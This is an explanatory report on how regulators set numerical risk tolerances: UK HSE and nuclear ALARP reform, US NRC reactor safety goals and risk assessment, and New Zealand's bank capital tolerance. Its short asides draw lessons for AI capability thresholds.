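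British law does set binding numerical limits for radiation, but they apply to dose, a surrogate for risk that inspectors can measure with a badge worn on a worker's clothing. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) gives the legal limits on a person's yearly dose as 20 millisieverts for workers and 1 for the public. Under the standard model, each millisievert adds about 0.005 percentage points to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer. A worker's full yearly dose of 20 would therefore add about 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, which matches HSE's ceiling.

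Limits for chemicals were harder to set because HSE often lacked the data to link exposure to a probability of disease. For some substances, it looked for a level at which researchers had seen no harm, then divided that level by a factor to allow for uncertainty. For dangerous substances with no known safe level, it usually set the maximum at the level that was reasonably practicable for the work where exposure was hardest to control, and required firms to go lower if they could.

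Capability thresholds for AI are closer to the limits on chemicals than to those on radiation. A regulator can measure a model's score on a test, but nobody has established how much a higher score raises the chance of a disaster. A threshold with a generous allowance for error might still be useful. Setting the threshold at what the industry finds practicable would be riskier, because the developer with the most difficulty controlling its models could set the limit for everyone.

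### When there is no good practice to follow

ALARP is easiest to apply where firms and inspectors have decades of experience. For a new technology, HSE tells inspectors to start with whatever existing good practice applies, then ask whether further measures would reduce the risk. HSE presumes that the firm will take those measures. A firm that declines must compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it, working from "first principles", either by judgement alone or with a cost-benefit analysis.

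That presumption could be useful even if nobody can estimate the probability of harm. A regulator could ask a developer why it had not spent another month testing a model, or restricted who could use it, and expect a reasoned answer. Neither side needs a precise probability to argue that a precaution would cost almost nothing or would barely reduce the risk. The method fails for expensive measures against very uncertain dangers, such as cancelling a major release, where an AI regulator would most want a clear answer.

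HSE expects firms to deal with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, not every imaginable hazard. Whether they must deal with a foreseeable but unlikely event depends on how bad it would be. AI developers would have difficulty arguing that harm from dangerous abilities was unforeseeable, since several have published descriptions of those they expect their models might gain. HSE also holds that uncertainty does not justify delaying preventive action.

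If the regulator waited for consensus, agreeing on good practice for AI would be slow, and a recognised method could soon be out of date. Some good practice could come from established standards in other fields, such as information security for preventing the theft of models and the control of dangerous biological materials for laboratory testing. There is no equally established standard for showing that a highly capable model will not act against its instructions.

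### The dispute over nuclear regulation

HSE developed its framework for nuclear power, and much of the recent criticism also comes from that field. The prime minister appointed a taskforce, led by Fingleton, to review nuclear regulation. In November 2025 it reported that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, partly because regulators and companies were making costly decisions out of proportion to the risk.

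One of his main examples is a radiation target used by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates nuclear sites in HSE's place. ONR used the standard cancer model to convert HSE's one-in-a-million line into a dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year for anyone outside a site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from nature and medicine, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. Canadian and Japanese operators typically plan for between 0.1 and 0.3 millisieverts a year.

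Defenders of the target reply that it only marks the point where inspectors should stop asking for more. Fingleton answered that ONR also describes its targets as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", so companies design to meet them. He is probably right about how companies behave, since a firm that needs a regulator's approval has good reason to aim for any number the regulator publishes. The comparison with natural radiation is weaker, because HSE's framework is deliberately stricter about risks that others impose, and receiving a large natural dose already doesn't mean people should accept more from a power station.

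His better argument is that ONR's conversion produces a more precise figure than the science supports. ONR relied on a model from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which warns against using it to calculate deaths from very low doses, where the effects are uncertain. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by converting a tiny tolerable probability into a precise test score.

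Fingleton also argued that companies and inspectors treat examples of good practice as compulsory. When Hitachi-GE sought approval for a reactor design, some inspectors cited a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B, although the two designs were fundamentally different. One alternative would have needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR accepted the original design after much delay and expense. HSE tells its inspectors that ALARP does not mean continually raising standards, but British critics quoted by Nuclear Engineering International say it "sometimes functions as a ratchet".

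According to Fingleton, companies share the blame because they often find it easier to add a precaution than to argue. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, pressed for a proportionate approach to earthquake protection at a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months. Outsiders cannot easily check these cases because the taskforce left the supporting evidence out of the report's main text, partly to let people speak openly. The British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* adds that excessive paperwork can be dangerous, because staff become good at passing audits while losing touch with the plant.

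#### Whether "gross" belongs in the test

Fingleton found that the nuclear industry in practice uses a disproportion factor of 10 at the upper end of the tolerable region and 1 at the lower end. But the courts have not been consistent. Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the law. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, dates the remark to 2011 and notes that the issue matters well beyond nuclear power. Lawyers disagree about whether the remark is binding.

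In the worked example, the 100 neighbours of a plant were entitled to a safety measure costing up to £1.65 million, because the operator could refuse only if the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the cost only had to exceed the benefit, that maximum would fall to £165,000. A regulator could therefore reduce the required spending by 90% without changing any published limit. Anyone judging a tolerability limit for AI would also need to know the rule for spending on risks that fall below it.

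Fingleton recommended that Parliament define proportionality in the 1974 Act. He also wanted ministers to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, arguing that this judgement about what society values should not be left to regulators. Ministers would then direct ONR to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable line as ALARP, unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to.

#### What the government has done

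In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, UK ministers accepted the complaint but chose a narrower response. They promised an independent expert panel that would define HSE's terms for the nuclear sector and report by June 2026. They said they would not review the framework, the radiation model or the legal dose limits. They also promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, consult on the wording by summer 2026 and finalise any changes by the end of the year. In a statement to Parliament, *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), ministers said this would not reduce protections for workers or the public.

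That promise will be hard to assess until the definition appears. A law that fixed the factor at 10 near the ceiling would roughly preserve current practice, while one that required only ordinary proportion would permit less spending on safety. The panel's independence is also limited. Regulators are to "consider and implement as appropriate" its advice, but the government said it would take further action if the result fell short of what Fingleton's recommendation intended.

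At the end of September, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that some of the panel's promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late, according to the Centre for British Progress, a think tank. The think tank also found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. It is unclear whether the panel has reported since.

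ONR has gone ahead with its own changes. It consulted on its safety assessment principles from July to September 2026 and expected to publish the final version in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). On 30 September it published a policy emphasising that good practice is a regulatory concept not prescribed by law, and that inspectors may draw on other industries. In World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, said the regulator could be more agile while remaining "unwavering on safety". ONR may have to revise its guidance again if the panel's definitions come later.

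In June 2025, HSE said of its tolerability framework that there is "no intent to change the principles". Fingleton reported five months later, so HSE was not responding to his criticisms. HSE was also reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors at the time, most of which date from 2001.

#### Objections to the reform

*A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, questions the reform's starting point, arguing that describing caution as inefficiency changes the baseline for judging what is proportionate. It regards caution as a foundation of nuclear law because an accident could be catastrophic. It also warns that closer ministerial direction could expose safety decisions to political and economic pressure. This concern is more serious because the government plans to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions.

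Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, of the University of Sussex, go further in a summary in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They say the government's programme rests on assumption and plays down safety risks, and they suspect that ministers are partly motivated by the need to sustain the industry that builds Britain's nuclear submarines. That motive, even if real, would not show that a particular safety measure was worth its cost.

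Both sides can find support in HSE's original documents. HSE wrote in 1992 that public discussion and representative institutions should settle decisions about major risks, which fits Fingleton's view that elected ministers should define what is tolerable. But HSE also valued its freedom to license nuclear sites without interference from government departments or the industry. Ministers who want more reactors have a reason to define tolerable risk generously, and so would ministers seeking AI investment. If Parliament set the limit after a public debate and an independent regulator applied it, ministers would have less opportunity to relax it for a favoured project.

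## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. Like HSE, it has set a numerical limit on the risk of death that a plant may impose on its neighbours. It has also converted that limit into accident frequencies that engineers can calculate for each reactor. Its experience therefore shows how far a regulator can check compliance with a limit on very rare disasters.

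### Why the agency set goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made "adequate protection" of the public the standard for licensing reactors, but did not define it. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from August 2025, officials licensed reactors for two decades without directly addressing how safe was safe enough. They could not calculate the risk they were accepting, because no method existed until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Instead, they made cautious assumptions about a few hypothetical accidents and relied on defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection in case one fails.

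In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission and an NRC inquiry both recommended that the agency explain its safety philosophy better. NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, asked for numerical safety goals and in 1980 offered a trial set that gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. NRC proposed its own version in 1982, began a two-year trial in 1983 and adopted the final policy statement in August 1986.

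The statement has two qualitative goals. The first is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The second is that their risks to society should be comparable to or lower than those of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

The 1982 draft also included the goal of keeping risks to society "as low as reasonably achievable", which is similar to Britain's ALARP duty. NRC dropped those words in 1983 and told staff not to do further cost-benefit analysis for plants that met all the numerical objectives. The US regulator can therefore stop asking for more once a plant meets the goals, while a British firm below HSE's ceiling must keep looking for reasonable improvements.

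### From death rates to numbers

NRC interpreted "no significant additional risk" as 0.1% of the risk that people already face. The resulting figures imply an ordinary risk of about 5 in 10,000 a year for accidental death and 2 in 1,000 a year for death from cancer:

- Prompt deaths from a reactor accident: 5/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 5 in 10 million a year
- Cancer deaths from the plant: 2/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 2 in a million a year

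The first objective covers the average person within a mile of the plant, and the second, for cancer, covers the population within ten miles. NRC had originally proposed 50 miles for the second. The smaller radius is stricter because it excludes distant residents, who would receive little radiation and bring down the average. The two figures add up to 2.5 in a million, one-fortieth of HSE's ceiling for the public.

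The NRC defended the 0.1% figure as low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry. It added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant, so the figure is a judgement rather than the result of a calculation. The method also ties the permitted risk from reactors to unrelated dangers, so a rise in road deaths would increase it.

Neither objective limits societal risk, although one of the two goals is about society. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective does not depend on how many people a plant endangers. A plant that just met this objective would cause an average of one cancer death every 50 years if 10,000 people lived within ten miles, and two every year if a million did.

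The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of the 1983 version of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. It promised to keep them very low by other means. An AI regulator that made the same exception would leave out deliberate misuse, including attacks with biological weapons.

### Core damage and early releases

Calculating deaths requires assumptions about weather, evacuation and where people live. NRC therefore uses two surrogate measures that depend more on the plant itself. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC guide, define them as follows:

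- *Core damage frequency* is how often, on average, a reactor core would overheat and suffer severe fuel damage, with enough radioactive material involved to affect public health if it escaped.
- *Large early release frequency* is how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape before emergency measures, such as evacuation, could protect the people nearby.

| Surrogate measure | Guideline per reactor per year | Objective it stands in for | Highest average chance of death, per event, that meets the objective |
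|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Cancer deaths, 2 in a million | 1 in 50 |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | Prompt deaths, 5 in 10 million | 1 in 20 |

The last column is each objective divided by its guideline. If a large early release would kill more than one in 20 of the people within a mile, a plant could meet the guideline and still miss the objective.

The NRC's first attempt to use a limit on releases as a surrogate for its health objectives failed. Its 1986 statement suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large". Staff worked on a definition until 1993, when they concluded that any they chose would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The advisory committee had warned that a surrogate should not be so cautious that it becomes a new policy. The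 NRC could discover the mismatch because it had a way to estimate the deaths a release would cause, whereas regulators have no such method for the capability thresholds used in AI.

#### How the numbers affect decisions

NRC staff use the safety goals to judge whether the agency's detailed regulations are strict enough as a whole. A plant must comply with those regulations, but the NRC does not license it by comparing its risk with the goals. In 1990 the agency's commissioners decided that risk calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

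The surrogate measures have more influence on changes to existing plants. An owner that wants more time to repair a backup pump, for example, can calculate how much the delay would increase the core damage frequency. NRC treats an increase of 1 in a million a year as small. If a plant's core damage frequency is already above 1 in 10,000 a year, NRC expects its owner to propose only changes that do not increase the risk.

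The NRC also consults the goals before it imposes new requirements on existing plants. Unless a requirement is needed for adequate protection, the NRC must show that it would substantially increase safety and that this benefit would justify the cost. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) identified the guidelines for this analysis as the main area that the 1986 statement had influenced. The goals can therefore protect plant owners from expensive requirements as well as the public from accidents.

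Inspectors use risk calculations to decide how serious a fault is and how large a team to send after an incident. The NRC maintains its own risk models of all operating US reactors for this work, so it does not have to rely on the owners' figures.

In the 1980s, reactor designers adopted a stricter target for new plants, a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000. The commissioners welcomed it but said they would not turn the industry's objectives into requirements. AI companies might also be more willing to announce strict targets if they knew the regulator would not automatically make those targets compulsory. The public would then have no guarantee, however, that the companies would keep to them.

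### How engineers calculate the chance of core damage

Probabilistic risk assessment sets out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Engineers start with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, a fire or a power cut, and draw an event tree that branches at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. For each safeguard, they also draw a fault tree, which traces its failure back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

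Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once every 20 years on average. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 2,500. If staff then fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten, the frequency of core damage by this path is

1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/10 = 1 in 500,000 a year

Analysts calculate a plant's overall likelihood of core damage by adding up the likelihoods of all the paths that lead to it, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains.

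The calculation can greatly underestimate the risk if one cause can disable several safeguards. Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that whatever cuts the outside power, such as a flood, disables both generators. The frequency more than triples, to about 1 in 140,000. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear complex in Japan, where the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. If each generator had an independent 1-in-10 chance of failing in a year, the chance of losing 12 would have been about 1 in 100 billion.

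Analysts express uncertainty about the result as a range. In an example from Siu and colleagues, the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a plant's core damage frequency is below 1 in a million and a 5% chance that it is above 1 in 10,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 37,000 because the high values pull it up. The NRC compares the mean with its guideline of 1 in 10,000, so this plant passes despite the 5% chance that it exceeds the guideline. The published ranges usually reflect uncertainty about inputs, such as how often pumps fail. They leave out errors in the model itself, sabotage, and accidents nobody has thought of.

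These assessments have improved safety even where their totals were doubtful. The 1975 study found that a small pipe break could matter more than the large one that engineers had designed plants to survive, though within four years the commissioners said they did not regard its estimates of overall risk as reliable. Later studies drew attention to total power failures, and in 1988 NRC required plants to be able to withstand one for a set time.

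### Predicted and observed accidents

Raju counted eight reactors worldwide that had suffered core-damage accidents by the end of 2012, in 15,247 reactor-years of commercial operation. They were two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Greifswald in East Germany, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and three at Fukushima.

| Measure | Core damage frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Average calculated by owners of 61 US reactors | About 1 in 20,000 |
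| NRC's guideline | 1 in 10,000 |
| Worldwide record, counting Fukushima once | 1 in 2,541 |
| Worldwide record, counting Fukushima three times | 1 in 1,906 |

The worldwide rate is roughly eight to ten times the average that US owners calculated. If every reactor in the world had exactly met the NRC's guideline, the expected number of accidents over that period would have been about 1.5, and the chance of six or more, if accidents were independent, about 1 in 200.

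Raju mainly disputed the much lower figures that manufacturers gave for new reactors, from about 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 10 million a year. He concluded that the accident record rules them out with near certainty, even if safety had improved exponentially.

Siu and colleagues reply that the comparison treats all reactors as interchangeable. Designs, sites and regulations differ between countries, and owners have improved their plants after accidents and risk studies. Estimates made after Fukushima also ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, depending on what researchers counted. Some included 11 accidents and others only three, and some looked only at certain types of reactor. The project behind the guide began when an NRC commissioner wanted to answer critics of risk assessment, but Siu and colleagues accept that analysts should re-examine their methods when calculations differ greatly from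 experience.

Their objection is strongest for the United States. American reactors had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the true rate was one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was still about 17%. The American record is compatible with the owners' calculations, but also with a rate more than ten times higher. Raju's evidence is enough to reject any claim that the world's reactors as a whole were as safe as the manufacturers' figures implied, but it is weaker against such claims about a new design that had not yet operated.

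Operating experience alone cannot confirm such low figures either. To be 95% confident that the accident frequency is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a regulator would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, roughly twice what the world had accumulated by 2012. For a frequency below 1 in 10 million, it would need about 30 million reactor-years.

The NRC can still check parts of the calculation. Pumps and valves fail often enough for the agency to measure their failure rates, which it found generally agreed with those used in risk assessments. It also studies near misses and reports on them every year under a mandate from Congress. These checks would reveal an unreliable generator but might miss a flood risk that the model omitted.

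Siu and colleagues added up the calculated frequencies for all US reactors and estimated the chance of a core-damage accident somewhere in the country at about 1 in 200 a year, or 5% over ten years.

### Evacuation and contaminated land

The safety goals cover only health. In 1980 the advisory committee considered the loss of farmland and water supplies but could not find a sound basis for a limit. In 1997 NRC staff acknowledged that contamination could be a major harm to society, as it was after Chernobyl in 1986. In 2000 they still advised against a numerical goal because their tools for predicting contamination far from a plant were weak. They suggested adding a sentence against harm to the environment, but the commissioners declined to issue a revised statement.

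The Fukushima accident showed how much harm the NRC's safety goals leave out. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) reports $166 billion in damage and at least 573 immediate deaths from the evacuation. It also estimates a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly every 60 to 150 years. The prompt-death objective excludes the evacuation deaths because it covers only the acute effects of radiation.

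The accident would not have counted as a large early release either. Evacuation began after about six hours, before the three damaged reactors began releasing radioactive material at about 15, 66 and 109 hours. Siu and colleagues therefore treat Chernobyl as the only large early release in the history of nuclear power. A regulator that used only this measure would not have counted one of the most expensive industrial accidents ever.

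In 2012 NRC staff asked the commissioners whether to change how the agency treated economic damage. A majority of the advisory committee wanted to explore broader changes, which could have included a policy on property damage modelled on the safety goals. The commissioners chose only to update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis. They wrote that economic harm should not have the same regulatory status as adequate protection of health and safety. That priority is defensible, but it leaves the United States without a stated limit on the chance that an accident makes a region uninhabitable. An AI regulator that counted only deaths would similarly have no limit on the risk of economic damage from attacks on banks or power grids.

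### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The 1986 statement was still unchanged when NRC published its history in August 2025, but in March 2026 NRC issued Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors that gives risk assessment a larger role. Applicants propose their own overall measures of risk and the levels they aim to meet, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026). This suits reactors without a conventional core, for which "core damage" may not be a useful measure. But NRC must then judge whether each applicant's targets are demanding enough, as well as whether the design meets them.

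An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations more broadly. On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed changes to reactor licensing, oversight and siting, and said they could save up to $1.86 billion. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism" and speed up the safe deployment of reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

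The order also told the NRC to reconsider the standard model of how radiation causes cancer. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reported that the agency decided to keep the model but proposed removing the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Edwin Lyman objected in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that workers and the public could receive higher doses just to save the industry money. Without that requirement, protection would depend more on the legal dose limits.

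## New Zealand's central bank and its 1-in-200-year tolerance for a banking collapse

Banks fund their lending partly with their owners' money, called capital, and partly with money borrowed from depositors and other creditors. The owners bear losses first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before its depositors are in danger.

Bank regulators set minimum levels of capital because owners tend to invest too little in a bank if they expect the government to rescue it. In 2019 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (RBNZ), which regulates the country's banks, based its minimum on tolerating a systemic banking crisis once in 200 years. In 2025 it dropped the number, described its risk appetite in words and relaxed the capital rules.

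### What the number meant

The clearest account of the old tolerance is in RBNZ's August 2025 consultation paper, *2025 Review of key capital settings*. The banking system as a whole was to have enough capital that only a shock expected once in 200 years would exhaust it. Smaller shocks, expected once in 50 or 100 years, might still cause individual banks to fail.

A 1-in-200 chance is 0.5% a year. Over the life of a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one collapse is 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14%.

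The tolerance defined the harm as the loss of all the banking system's capital, set the period at one year, and applied to all the banks together. That covered most of what an outsider would need to know, but the tolerance did not include a required level of confidence.

### How RBNZ defended it

RBNZ defended the 1-in-200 tolerance mainly with a cost-benefit analysis. It assumed that a crisis would cost 63% of a year's GDP, including the present value of output lost over many later years. At an annual risk of 1 in 200, the expected cost of crises is 0.5% × 63%, or about 0.32% of GDP a year. At 1 in 100, it is 0.63%. Halving the risk is worth about 0.3% of GDP a year, so it makes sense if the extra capital costs the economy less than that. In *Comments on RBNZ capital review*, Beck (2025) noted that RBNZ's 2019 analysis had found lower average GDP at 1 in 100 than at 1 in 200.

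The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of a crisis. In 2019 RBNZ looked at estimates from 19% to 153% of GDP. Moving from a 1-in-100 to a 1-in-200 risk is worth 0.1% of GDP a year at the low end and nearly 0.8% at the high end.

RBNZ also pointed out that the number matched its approach to insurance, where regulators commonly require each company to hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss. The comparison is weak, because the failure of one insurer mainly hurts its own customers, while the collapse of every large bank would hurt almost everyone. If anything, this difference suggests that the limit for the banking system should have been stricter.

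Finally, RBNZ ran focus groups to learn how comfortable New Zealanders were with risks to financial stability. HSE had instead inferred what people would tolerate from dangers they already lived with. But few people have a settled view on whether to tolerate a banking collapse once in 100 years or once in 200, and their answers in a focus group probably depend on how the question is asked.

According to Vickers (2025), in *Report for the RBNZ 2025 Review of key capital settings*, RBNZ compared several levels of capital, and the one that looked best for the economy turned out to correspond to roughly 1 in 200. The analysis weighed gains and losses of output equally and gave no extra weight to disasters. If so, the number came largely from the cost-benefit analysis, though critics often treated it as an arbitrary choice by a timid regulator. Anyone who wanted a different number would then have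 had to dispute the estimates behind it.

### From a probability to a capital ratio

To connect capital with probability, RBNZ used a model that also underlies international bank rules. It assumes that borrowers' fortunes depend partly on their own luck and partly on one shared factor, the state of the economy. In its standard form, the share of lending that banks lose in a year will exceed the following amount with probability *p*:

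LGD × Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*)) / √(1 − R)]

PD is the yearly chance that a borrower defaults, LGD is the share of a loan that the bank loses when that happens, and R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of borrowers default in an average year, banks lose 40% of each defaulted loan, and R is 0.2. Losses would then exceed 5.1% of lending once in 100 years and 6.3% once in 200 years, so a 1-in-200 tolerance would require capital equal to 6.3% of lending. RBNZ also ran the model in reverse to calculate the chance that losses would exhaust a given level of capital.

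R matters a great deal and is hard to measure, because it has to reflect how borrowers behave in a crisis. If R is 0.3 in the example, the same capital runs out about once in 74 years. RBNZ acknowledged that New Zealand has little modern experience of severe banking crises, so it had little local data to check inputs like R.

Regulators express the resulting requirement as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer loans count for less. The 2019 decision raised the requirement for New Zealand's largest banks from 10.5% to 18%, to be phased in by July 2028.

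### What critics said in 2019

The proposals drew more than 170 submissions. Reddell (2019), in *Submission to Reserve Bank of New Zealand on Capital Review Paper 4*, focused on the much higher minimum for common equity, the safest form of capital, made up of shareholders' money and retained profits. In *Proposed RBNZ changes should ensure a level playing field*, the state-owned bank Kiwibank said it had told RBNZ that the industry was already stable. Lubberink (2022), commenting on the same proposals, thought banks could not practically raise NZ$25 billion of new equity in such a small market. He also objected that RBNZ relied on common equity and did not set extra requirements for individual banks based on their weaknesses, as supervisors elsewhere do.

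*Willis holds a trump card for RBNZ's capital review*, an article from the New Zealand Initiative, a business-backed think tank, reported that RBNZ expected the rules to reduce GDP by up to 0.32% a year, while independent analysts put the loss closer to 1%. If a crisis costs 63% of GDP, a yearly cost of 0.32% is worth paying to cut the chance of a crisis from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. A yearly cost of 1% is worth paying only if the chance was at least about 1 in 48 before the rules. Because RBNZ had published its tolerance, anyone could calculate how likely a crisis would have to be without the rules to justify their cost.

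It was also easy for opponents to attack. ANZ (2025), the country's largest bank, later described the policy as putting aside an extra $20 billion "in case of a 1-in-200-year event". Banks lend this capital out like any other funding, and some might need it in a much milder downturn, but ANZ's description makes it sound like idle money kept for a remote emergency.

### Why RBNZ dropped the number

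By 2024 banks and others were telling two official inquiries into banking competition that the capital rules were too conservative and held back growth. That December the finance minister, Nicola Willis, issued a new Financial Policy Remit, a statement of priorities that RBNZ must by law consider but need not obey. In it she put more weight on competition and efficiency, and accepted that individual firms will sometimes fail. According to Scoop's *Reserve Bank Capital Review Welcomed*, she had also sent RBNZ a letter asking it to look at several rules that might limit competition.

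In March 2025, RBNZ (2025) announced that its board had agreed to a review. Christian Hawkesby, then leading the central bank, said that some of the complaints were incorrect but most could be tested. A 2021 law had created the board and made it responsible for deciding how much risk RBNZ would accept in its rules for banks.

RBNZ gave two reasons for abandoning the "1-in-X" form. It knew of no other country that used it, and wanted to be closer to international practice. It also wanted to consider new ways of handling a failing bank, and thought that a single probability could not describe them. The second reason is much better, because a limit that counts all crises the same is misleading if some do a third as much damage as others. But RBNZ could have solved that problem by publishing two probabilities.

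RBNZ replaced the 1-in-200-year tolerance with a comparison of its rules against those of other countries. The consultancy Oliver Wyman found that New Zealand's requirements for high-quality capital were probably among the strictest in the group it studied, although several others in the group required more loss-absorbing funding in total.

Comparing capital requirements with those of other countries is a poor substitute for setting a risk tolerance. Carletti and Bruno (2025), in *Comments on the Proposed Review of Capital Settings*, pointed out that regulators elsewhere often add requirements for individual banks, ranging from about 1% to 3.5% in the euro area. New Zealand has no equivalent. They also thought that Eastern European countries, whose banks are often foreign-owned, were better comparators than Britain or Australia. Even well-chosen countries may all relax their rules together,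 and a country that only tries to stay near their average will then accept more risk without ever deciding to. AI regulators who compared their limits with each other's could come to accept more risk in the same way.

### The new statement of appetite

The wording that replaced the number is in RBNZ's December 2025 decision document, *2025 Review of key capital settings* (2025), which has the same title as the consultation paper. RBNZ has a "low appetite" for events that could materially damage financial stability. It does "not operate a zero-failure regime" and has a moderate tolerance for the failure of individual firms if the damage is understood and manageable.

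RBNZ described the change since 2019 as a move from an "extremely low" likelihood of failure to one that is "low (but not extremely low)". But it expected failures to do less damage, because a 2023 law had given it more power to deal with failing banks. In the same document, RBNZ also commits to minimising the likelihood of failure and relying less on reducing the damage, which is nearly the opposite of what it had just decided.

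### The decisions of December 2025

For the four largest banks, all Australian-owned, RBNZ reduced the requirement for common equity and added a requirement for loss-absorbing debt, which each bank issues to its Australian parent. If a bank gets into serious trouble, RBNZ can cancel the debt or convert it into shares, which restores the bank's capital at the parent's expense.

| Largest banks, NZ$ billion | September 2025 | 2028 under the 2019 plan | New rules |
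|---|---|---|---|
| Common equity | 46.0 | 50.5 | 42.6 |
| Other capital and loss-absorbing debt | 11.6 | 15.8 | 29.5 |

Common equity falls by $3.4 billion, or 7%, from its actual level, and by nearly $8 billion compared with the 2019 plan. The largest banks will need common equity equal to 12% of risk-weighted assets, other capital equal to 3% and loss-absorbing debt equal to 6%. The total of 21% is higher than the 18% in the 2019 plan, but less of it absorbs losses without anyone having to intervene.

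RBNZ kept its assumption that a large crisis costs 63% of GDP, and assumed that a milder one, in which the new debt works as intended, costs 20%. Its estimates for the new rules, compared with the 2019 plan, were as follows.

| Effect | Share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| More output because loans are cheaper | +0.15% |
| Higher expected cost of crises | −0.15% |
| Less money going to overseas owners of banks | +0.12% |
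| Total | +0.12% |

The total gain is about NZ$500 million a year, with a range from −0.02% to +0.19%. The first two effects cancel out, so New Zealand is not expected to produce more. The whole gain is money that borrowers would otherwise have paid to the banks' Australian owners. It depends on the banks passing their savings on to borrowers, and if they pass on only half, the country loses slightly.

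RBNZ's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026), which followed in February, included a version of the plan with one percentage point more common equity. That version had a central estimate of 0.13%, with a range from 0.02% to 0.17%. RBNZ chose the riskier plan, even though the alternative had a slightly better central estimate and no expected loss in any test. It regarded the difference as marginal and said its choice fitted its risk appetite. Because the risk appetite was by then stated only in words, nobody could check whether the alternative fitted it less well.

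Some banks had wanted RBNZ to go further and adopt Australia's ratios. RBNZ estimated that this would leave New Zealand worse off by 0.03% of GDP a year. The New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, had already complained in its *Submission* that RBNZ was relying on the "same flawed analytical framework" as in 2019.

### What the outside experts advised

RBNZ had asked three economists to challenge its analysis: Thorsten Beck, Elena Carletti (who wrote with Brunella Bruno) and Sir John Vickers, who led a British commission on banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis. All three were wary of reducing common equity and doubtful about the new debt.

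Vickers wrote of the option RBNZ later chose, "On current evidence I would not take it." He thought the version with more common equity was clearly better, though still a risk, and saw considerable merit in the 2019 policy. He also pointed out that loss-absorbing debt is cheap partly because investors think the government might rescue the bank before they lose anything. The more certain they are to bear losses, the more they will charge, so the debt cannot easily be both very cheap and very reliable. Having the parent company hold the debt might help, but in a crisis the Australian authorities could resist letting Australian banks take the losses.

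Beck knew of no case in which a regulator had used such debt to deal with a failing bank. He thought it premature to rely on the debt before New Zealand had finished its plans for handling bank failures, which RBNZ expects to complete in 2028 or 2029. He proposed a numerical trigger that would force RBNZ to act but leave it free to act earlier. Carletti and Bruno warned that automatic triggers could make a panic worse, that discretionary ones might be used too late, and that investors might sue in either case.

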